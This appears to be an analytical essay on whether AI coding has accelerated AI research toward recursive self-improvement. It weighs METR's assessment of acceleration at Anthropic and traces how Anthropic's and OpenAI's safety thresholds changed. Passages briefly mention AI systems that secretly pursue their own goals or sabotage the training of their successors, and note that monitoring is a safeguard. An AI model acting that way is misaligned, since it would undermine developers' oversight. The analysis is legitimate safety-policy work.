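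Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines doesn't measure their quality. It also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the new model, Mythos Preview, as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

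Claude was much less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong decision, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

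Sceptics emphasised this gap in June. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers saw a great distance between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that run the whole enterprise. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, thought shortages of data and computing power stood in the way. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in Anthropic's account, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

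In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a broader measure. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

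This index covers much more than code, which makes it a better guide to self-improvement, but Claude helped rate its own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Even if every rating is right, the index measures only who does the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without getting better models any sooner.

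OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. The company reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every human workday. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures effort, and an agent that spends a day on a bad idea still adds a workday to the total. OpenAI also reported in the same blog post that the median researcher was spending over $600 a day running agents, which at least shows that the company thinks they are worth paying for.

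The gap between activity and results is easier to see outside the AI companies. In an independent study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. But they studied ordinary software, and app makers may run out of things users want long before an AI company runs out of experiments to try.

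### Amdahl's law

Anthropic explains gaps like this with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. The company had already run into this when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it, and review became the bottleneck.

Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of the time it takes to do AI research, and AI makes coding *s* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Work that used to take a year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so

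total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is 40% of research work and AI makes it eight times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.54. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% of the work would remain, and the speed-up couldn't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

| Coding's share of the work (*p*) | Speed-up if coding is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
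|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.50 |

Faster coding alone can't double the pace of research unless coding makes up at least half of the work, and at exactly half it would have to become instantaneous. If coding becomes eight times faster, it has to make up at least four sevenths of the work, or about 57%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable figure for coding's share of AI research, and the eightfold gain comes from Anthropic's count of lines of code, which the company itself doesn't accept as a measure of productivity.

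Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result fits the formula with plausible numbers. Treating the 180% rise in activity as *s* = 2.8 and the 30% rise in releases as the total speed-up gives coding a share of about 36%.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they take on new tasks when coding gets easier. Anthropic says that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so most of the estimated saving did nothing to bring the next model closer, though fewer errors presumably helped a little.

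More importantly, AI could speed up other parts of the work too. Suppose coding is 40% of the work and becomes eight times as fast, running and analysing experiments is 30% and becomes three times as fast, and the remaining 30% is unchanged. The work now takes 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45 of the time, a speed-up of about 2.2. At this point, a modest speed-up in the unchanged 30% would save more time than a further speed-up in coding.

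### The speed-up that METR measured

The best evidence for the innocent explanation came from Anthropic, the company in the best position to know. AI was writing over 80% of the code, but in August 2026 Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and didn't believe its models had reached the safety policy threshold that depends on such a doubling.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, had already criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warned that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That objection applies to anyone who has moved their bar for alarm all the way to full automation.

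METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled, and that it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

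The pace could have doubled for reasons other than AI, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and something else accounted for the rest.

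Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true of everything that limits progress, progress would be twelve times as fast. With *s* = 12 and an overall speedup of 1.8, Amdahl's formula gives *p* as about 0.48. Roughly half of the process would then be work that the staff do, and the other half would be something AI hadn't sped up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Another explanation is that the staff were exaggerating. Both are probably true to some extent.

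METR disclosed a serious weakness at the top of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80%. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by exactly how much. The assessment also covers only one company, and benchmarks capture tasks that are easy to measure, on which AI tends to improve fastest.

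Even so, it is far better evidence than a count of lines of code, and it surprised people who had discounted AI coding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The change is clear only with the unreleased models included.

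On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold, but that this was uncertain. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

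In the summer of 2026, an outsider could reasonably claim that AI coding had arrived without an acceleration. By the end of the year, that claim was doubtful. If METR is right, the acceleration began about eight months after Claude Code appeared, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could see it.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Someone could accept METR's whole assessment and still say that the feared event hadn't happened. AI may have doubled the pace only by speeding people up, as Engelbart's tools might have, without starting a loop of self-improvement.

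Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared in September, work out what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. By this they mean that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. These are elasticities, each of which gives the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

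(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured on the Epoch index, at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

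To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave roughly no productivity gain at the start and, based on Anthropic's survey, a fourfold gain since then. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well short of 15%. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, in which case the true return is even lower.

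METR's later figure, a twelvefold gain, probably also falls short of 15% a point. It would reach 15% only if the models had gained no more than about 18 points since early 2025. Opus 4.8 had already gained 16, and Anthropic's internal models are stronger.

There are good reasons not to rely on this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about how AI capability affects research effort, and they call their calibration very rough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising, so the loop could be past the threshold now even if its average is still below it.

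Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could pass the threshold and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and poor at others. If a program needs both, the part AI improves less comes to make up most of the cost, much as in Amdahl's law. An improvement may also run into a ceiling. Code that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

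*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without self-amplification. The pace of progress is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for or against a runaway loop, whether a year passes without acceleration or the pace doubles.

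### How far a quiet year should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much weaker. Take a researcher who in early 2025 thinks there is a 50% chance that AI coding will soon bring runaway progress. AI coding arrives, and a year passes with no visible acceleration. Suppose she thinks a quiet year was 20% likely if her fear was right and 95% likely if it was wrong. Her confidence should fall to

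(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

That is a large drop, and she wouldn't be making excuses if she stopped treating AI coding as grounds for alarm. The numbers are invented, but any numbers on which a quiet year is much likelier under one hypothesis than the other will give a similar result. (Whether she should also worry less about self-improvement in general is a further question, since she might have been right about the danger and wrong about its sign.)

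The drop depends heavily on the 20% estimate. If she takes *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* seriously, she might think a quiet first year was 60% likely even if a runaway loop was on its way. Her confidence would then fall only to about 0.39. She should still move her bar a little, but she shouldn't cross AI coding off her list.

She should also be willing to raise her confidence again. Suppose she started from 0.17, read METR's assessment, and thought a doubling due mostly to AI was 70% likely if coding soon brings runaway progress and 20% likely otherwise. Her confidence should then rise to about 0.42. A researcher who stopped treating coding as a sign because the year seemed quiet, but doesn't change her mind at all on learning that it wasn't so quiet, is applying her standard in only one direction.

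The year seemed quieter to people outside Anthropic, who couldn't see the scores of unreleased models as employees could. Outsiders therefore had a better excuse than employees for saying "nothing has happened yet."

### The same defence for sceptics

If concerned researchers can drop AI coding as a bad proxy, people who deny that machines are intelligent can drop chess for the same reason. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, puts the same assumption first in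 its list of fallacies. On this view, Deep Blue was not progress towards general intelligence, and people who had expected it to be were right to admit their mistake.

The same calculation gives more support to the people who gave up on chess as a sign of general intelligence than to the researcher who gave up on coding. Someone might have started out 50% confident that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him and could do nothing else. That result was perhaps 2% likely if the claim was true, allowing for some mistake about what the machine could do, and 95% likely if it was false, so confidence in the claim should fall to about 2%. The evidence against chess also arrived all at once and nobody has overturned it, while the evidence against coding was an absence that lasted a year or so and then came into question.

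Dreyfus's argument fits AI coding less well than Tegmark's description of coding as "the first step towards recursive self-improvement" might suggest. A monkey's skill at climbing doesn't help anybody build a rocket, but code that AI writes goes into the next AI system. So even if coding is only a first step, it makes later steps easier.

The obvious reply to these defences is that a proxy can't change people's minds if they drop it once a machine meets it. Suppose one person says nothing could persuade her that a machine is intelligent. Another says a machine that became chess champion would persuade him, but he drops that standard when one does. Neither ever calls a machine intelligent, though the second seemed more open-minded until the machine won. The same is true of a researcher who says AI coding would alarm her and then, when it arrives, says something else would instead.

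This doesn't show that the revision was wrong, since chess was a bad proxy regardless of when people noticed. But a proxy's flaw was often visible beforehand, and people who looked for it only after the milestone was reached are less credible. Dreyfus is more credible because he objected to treating early successes as first steps long before Deep Blue won. So are the participants in Field and colleagues' interviews who already doubted explosive growth in 2025. Barnett also said in June 2026 that data and computing power would be obstacles, before outsiders could know how Anthropic's year had gone. However, METR's failure to find significant bottlenecks counts against his view.

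### Coding as an early warning

Another reading of this history is that AI coding served its purpose as a warning sign, so nobody needs to defend dropping it. Concerned researchers who had called coding a precursor could say they moved on to looking for self-improvement itself, much as a doctor orders a scan after an abnormal blood test while still thinking that blood tests matter.

The dates fit fairly well, since alarm followed within about a year of the acceleration and within a few months of many Anthropic staff judging Claude's code about as good as a person's. Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and METR dates the acceleration from that October. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than a person's, and by the middle of 2026 they thought it was about as good. Employees of AI companies had published their open statement by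 August 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic later put the number of signatories at about 1,337. Amodei and Pachocki published their warnings in September.

AI coding could be a good sign of self-improvement even if, as Amdahl's law implies, coding alone probably couldn't have doubled the pace. An AI that can write and debug a large program can also do much of the work of running an experiment, so the arrival of AI coding was a reason to expect AI to take on more of the research soon afterwards. The jump from under 1% to 26% in Anthropic's index suggests that it did.

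It is less clear that coding is what alarmed people. Amodei cited the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and many of the employees had access to internal results. They might have raised the alarm at the same time even if nobody had thought of coding as a warning sign. If coding had worked as a warning sign, it would probably also have affected forecasts earlier, but Greenblatt, who follows these matters closely and knew how much code AI was writing, still expected a speed-up of no more than 1.3 times. Rodriguez says METR's assessment changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improvement was further off, by which time the acceleration was about a year old.

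## Company thresholds that trigger safety duties

An AI company may have promised, in a published policy, to act when a model shows a particular warning sign. Admitting that a model has met that threshold can mean months of security work or a delayed product, so the company has a reason to care exactly how the threshold is worded. Most individual researchers lack that reason. If they decide that AI coding was a poor warning sign, they can simply say so.

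This matters even if the company is honest. Suppose it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it acts and the model hasn't crossed, it loses 1 unit. If it does nothing and the model has crossed, the company loses 4 and the world as a whole loses 99. A company that weighs only its own losses will act once it puts the probability of crossing above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Everybody else would want it to act at 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the duty becomes four times as burdensome, the company will wait until the probability reaches 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. The numbers are invented, but the more a threshold obliges a company to do, the more evidence it will want before agreeing that a model has crossed.

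Anthropic has left an unusually full record of its safety thresholds. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, usually giving a reason. The original policy promised that if a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, and ASL-4 security is meant to stop governments.

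### A few hours of expert work

Anthropic's first test of autonomy used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could do more than half of them needed ASL-3 safeguards, according to readers of the 2023 text in the discussion under Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). The tasks were possible steps towards an AI that copies itself and survives without human help. Anthropic later described this level as the ability to do a wide range of "advanced software engineering tasks". Among the early statements, this threshold comes closest to making AI coding a trigger, though it reflected more concern about AI copying itself than about AI improving itself.

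Even careful readers disagreed about when a model would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had listed five example tasks, and when it tested Claude 3 Opus on them, it treated the pass mark as a warning level some way below the threshold. Stein-Perlman accused the company of quietly turning a threshold into a warning. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy disagreed, and another reader concluded that the threshold applied to the whole class of tasks and that the five were only a sample. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and apologised.

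The same reader also noticed that five tasks were too few for a reliable warning. A model able to do exactly half of all such tasks would fail at least three of the five half the time. One able to do 60% of them, and so already over the threshold, would still fail at least three about 32% of the time. Anthropic seems to have counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, which would partly offset this problem.

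In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt closer testing and faster preparation for ASL-3, but would no longer automatically trigger a duty. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought these abilities "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". The change raised the bar for a binding duty, and Anthropic gave no evidence for its new belief in the changelog. But even Stein-Perlman agreed that Claude 3 Opus hadn't crossed the old threshold, so Anthropic was not escaping a duty that already applied.

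Anthropic also relaxed a smaller duty in the same revision. It had promised to test its models every three months but completed one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one made teams rush their tests instead of improving them. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being but would be too long once models were close to being dangerous.

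### One junior researcher, or two years in one

The October 2024 revision also introduced a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Crossing it would require ASL-3 security.

Anthropic defined the acceleration in terms of *effective training compute*, which counts better methods as extra computing power. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed the equivalent of a further 2.8-fold and improvements made after the main training another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

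That is a demanding standard. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, other sources have to contribute about 290-fold a year instead of 8.4-fold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that progress from those sources therefore has to become 2.7 times as fast (ln 290 / ln 8.4 ≈ 2.7). He added that nobody can measure effective compute directly, and that by the time a company has observed a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress will already be faster than that. In the discussion, someone from SaferAI claimed that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. Someone replied with a part-by-part review of the policy, rejecting some of this criticism but agreeing that the threshold for AI research was now "much higher".

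In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* split the two conditions into separate thresholds. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining the risk from models that pursue unintended goals and how Anthropic had reduced it. The acceleration condition became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic said it was clarifying which abilities needed more than ASL-3, which is fair but omits that the duties became heavier while the bar stayed the same.

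But Anthropic also removed a phrase without mentioning it in the changelog. In October 2024 it planned to judge the entry-level test by a model's "performance on representative tasks". Without those words, it could use any evidence it found convincing, including staff opinions. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

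Two months later, Anthropic eased a security requirement without changing the threshold that triggers it. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who try to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the main danger from models able to do AI research was sabotage by those models. In the same month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, mainly because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

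### Claude Opus 4.6

Under version 2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Showing this became difficult with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so its scores no longer indicated how far it was from replacing a person. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff and reported that none thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

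On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

A survey of 16 people is weak evidence. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would have a 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, chance of including none of them. Staff opinion is also only a proxy for what the model can do. The respondents knew the job better than any outsider, but they could easily work out how a "yes" would affect their employer.

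METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had doubts about calibration and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research by itself in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one.

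The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the argument for it was inadequate. Adequate evidence arrived only after the release, though a threshold is supposed to work beforehand. This did no harm here, because the model was apparently well short of danger. With a model closer to being dangerous, the same delay could do harm. METR's agreement also doesn't settle whether Opus 4.6 could have done a junior researcher's job, because METR was judging the risk of catastrophe.

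If Anthropic bent its judgement to avoid the duty, it avoided little. It already had ASL-3 safeguards in force. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, because it no longer wanted to rely only on subjective assessments. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and the report was much the same as the written case that crossing would have required. Since Anthropic did most of what the threshold required anyway, its decision is hard to explain as a way of saving money or time.

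### The entry-level test disappears

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 couldn't. Under the new policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research when Anthropic determines that it could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. An AI could therefore do all of the company's junior research without crossing the threshold, as long as progress didn't double. This is the clearest rise in the bar for automated research in the whole record.

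Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy in its announcement. Fixed levels of ability had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models had clearly approached some levels but had not clearly passed them. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest standard for protecting models "currently not possible".

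None of this explains specifically why Anthropic had to drop the entry-level test. Ambiguity comes closest, since Anthropic had just had to rely on staff opinion to decide whether Opus 4.6 met the test, but its example of ambiguity was biological weapons. A doubling of progress is also no easier to recognise than a competent junior colleague. Anthropic wrote in July that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it was hard to turn into something measurable.

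Anthropic kept its concern that AI systems doing research might secretly pursue goals of their own. Version 3.0 added a separate threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expected this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors. It is probably lower than the entry-level test, because a system could meet it while still being a poor substitute for a junior researcher. Anthropic promised to describe the risk in Risk Reports published every three to six months.

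Anthropic also moved the burden of proof for automated research. Version 2 required the company to act unless it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but under version 3 the threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has crossed it. If the company thought there was a 30% chance that a model had crossed, it would have to act under version 2 but not under version 3.

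The biggest change was in what Anthropic committed to do. In 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It now listed what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it couldn't commit to doing all of it alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

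Anthropic kept two kinds of binding duty for models that cross the new threshold. It must let an outside reviewer see a nearly complete version of a Risk Report if the public version leaves out information that matters. It must also delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models are managing the risk well, it must match their risk management before continuing. Neither duty to delay applies if a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic remains free to pause at any time, as it made explicit in April.

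### What counts as doubling

Readers asked whether "two years of progress in one" meant that AI as a whole would advance twice as fast or that Anthropic's researchers would be twice as productive. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* clarified that the phrase meant progress in the overall abilities of AI. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means about 81-fold growth in a year, which doubling the researchers' output wouldn't necessarily achieve.

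The typical answer in Anthropic's March staff survey was a fourfold gain in output, and even half of that would have meant a doubling of productivity. If Anthropic had interpreted the threshold as a doubling of productivity, its models would probably have crossed it already. The interpretation it chose was more natural, since the company had defined the acceleration by the progress of AI models since October 2024. On this point, Anthropic clarified the threshold without changing it.

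Version 3.1 also changed the substance of the threshold. Anthropic said on its updates page that the revision didn't significantly change the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog. It added a second way to cross the threshold, which was for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. By itself, this addition could only make the threshold easier to reach, though the new condition is extremely demanding. Anthropic also replaced the fixed baseline of 2018–2024 with the pace it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to the research, and required it to be plausible that automation had caused much of the doubling.

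The new baseline could lower the threshold a great deal. Suppose AI progress has held steady at 30-fold a year but would have slowed to fivefold without AI tools. Doubling the fivefold rate means 5², or 25-fold, so the steady 30-fold pace would cross the threshold. Under version 3.0, which used a baseline of 35-fold, the same pace would have fallen far short of the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) closed this route on 8 July. Progress must now be double both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In the example, that means reaching 30², or 900-fold. Automation must also seem *likely* to cause further acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it *could*. Anthropic reasoned that if the overall pace is constant or slowing, there can be a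 strong argument that it will stay that way. It said it wanted to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement".

The bar fell in April and rose in July, ending up close to its February level on this point. Anthropic's reason is sound if the danger is a runaway loop, since a steady pace is evidence against one, but it is weaker if the danger is that people lose understanding and control of the research. In the example, the company would depend on AI for most of its progress, and its staff might understand much less of the research than they did when people did the work at the same pace.

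Anthropic was open about the change and also listed it in its *Risk Report* (2026) that August. The timing was awkward, though, because METR later thought it plausible that models Anthropic already had in mid-July had crossed the threshold.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | What crossing would require | Bar compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Doing over half of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | ASL-3 safeguards | None to compare |
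| 2.0, October 2024 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or two years of progress in one | ASL-3 security | Higher |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate thresholds | ASL-3 security and a written case for the first; at least ASL-4 security for the second | Unchanged, with heavier duties |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in some competitive situations | Higher, with lighter duties |
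| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling progress compared with no help from AI | As in 3.0 | Clearer, and lower if other progress slows |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but also double the fastest earlier sustained pace | As in 3.0 | Higher |

The day before Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, it was unsure whether its newest released model did. Under version 2, that doubt might have been enough to trigger the duty. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that an AI wrote and an editor checked, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of selling shares to the public. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build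 itself.

Anthropic admitted to crossing the threshold only after it had lightened the resulting duty, and the two may be connected. In 2025, a crossing would have required security strong enough to keep out governments before the company could continue. By November 2026, it mostly required openness to an outside reviewer. Under the earlier arithmetic, a company will act on weaker evidence when the duty is lighter. A company about to sell shares also has more to lose by staying quiet, because misleading investors is illegal. Either factor could have made Anthropic more willing to admit the crossing, and so could better evidence of an acceleration, which METR's October assessment had just supplied.

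### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, the company rated models from Low to Critical in four areas, including model autonomy. A model would be rated High for autonomy if, on a working codebase, it could carry out new machine-learning tasks that would take an expert engineer more than a month. One way for a model to be rated Critical was to do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and checking a way to halve the computing power needed. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still High after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that was still Critical.

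In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category. A model is now High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A High model requires stronger security. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

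It is hard to say whether the bar for High moved. The old and new descriptions are similar, since a mid-career engineer can handle month-long tasks, but OpenAI now considers how much the model helps its staff rather than what the model can do. For Critical, the 2025 measure of speed is much more demanding than the 2023 example, which a model would have met by finding a twofold efficiency gain by itself. If algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year, that gain equals log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, of a year's progress. Under the 2025 wording, the model would have to speed up progress fivefold and sustain that pace, unless OpenAI judged it to be a superhuman scientist.

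A doubling of speed can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's standard is a fivefold speed-up. Even a threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range for Anthropic, would fall well short of OpenAI's standard. OpenAI also attaches the heavier duty, a complete halt, to its higher threshold. This would be expected if heavier duties lead companies to set higher thresholds, but two companies are too few to establish that they do.

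In February 2026, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was below its High threshold for self-improvement. By August, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on AI agents, but the threshold depends on whether those agents are as good as a mid-career engineer. Under the threshold's wording, OpenAI makes that judgement itself, just as Anthropic's staff did under the entry-level test.

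Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November would adjust Pachocki's log-perplexity limits as safeguards improve, starting with developers' ability to monitor a model reliably. A promise not to pass a certain capability until a safeguard exists is logically equivalent to a promise to have the safeguard if a model has the capability, and Anthropic's policy began as the second kind of promise. In practice, Anthropic has had to find out after training a model whether it had crossed a threshold, while developers can track log-perplexity during training and stop at a limit.

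A limit of this kind would also rise by a rule known in advance. If monitoring became reliable, developers could move to the next limit without anyone having to explain why the old one no longer mattered. The weak point is the word "reliably", which is about as vague as "entry-level researcher". A company that decides for itself when its monitoring is good enough has the same reason to judge its safeguards generously as it once had to doubt its models' abilities.

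### Whether thresholds should move

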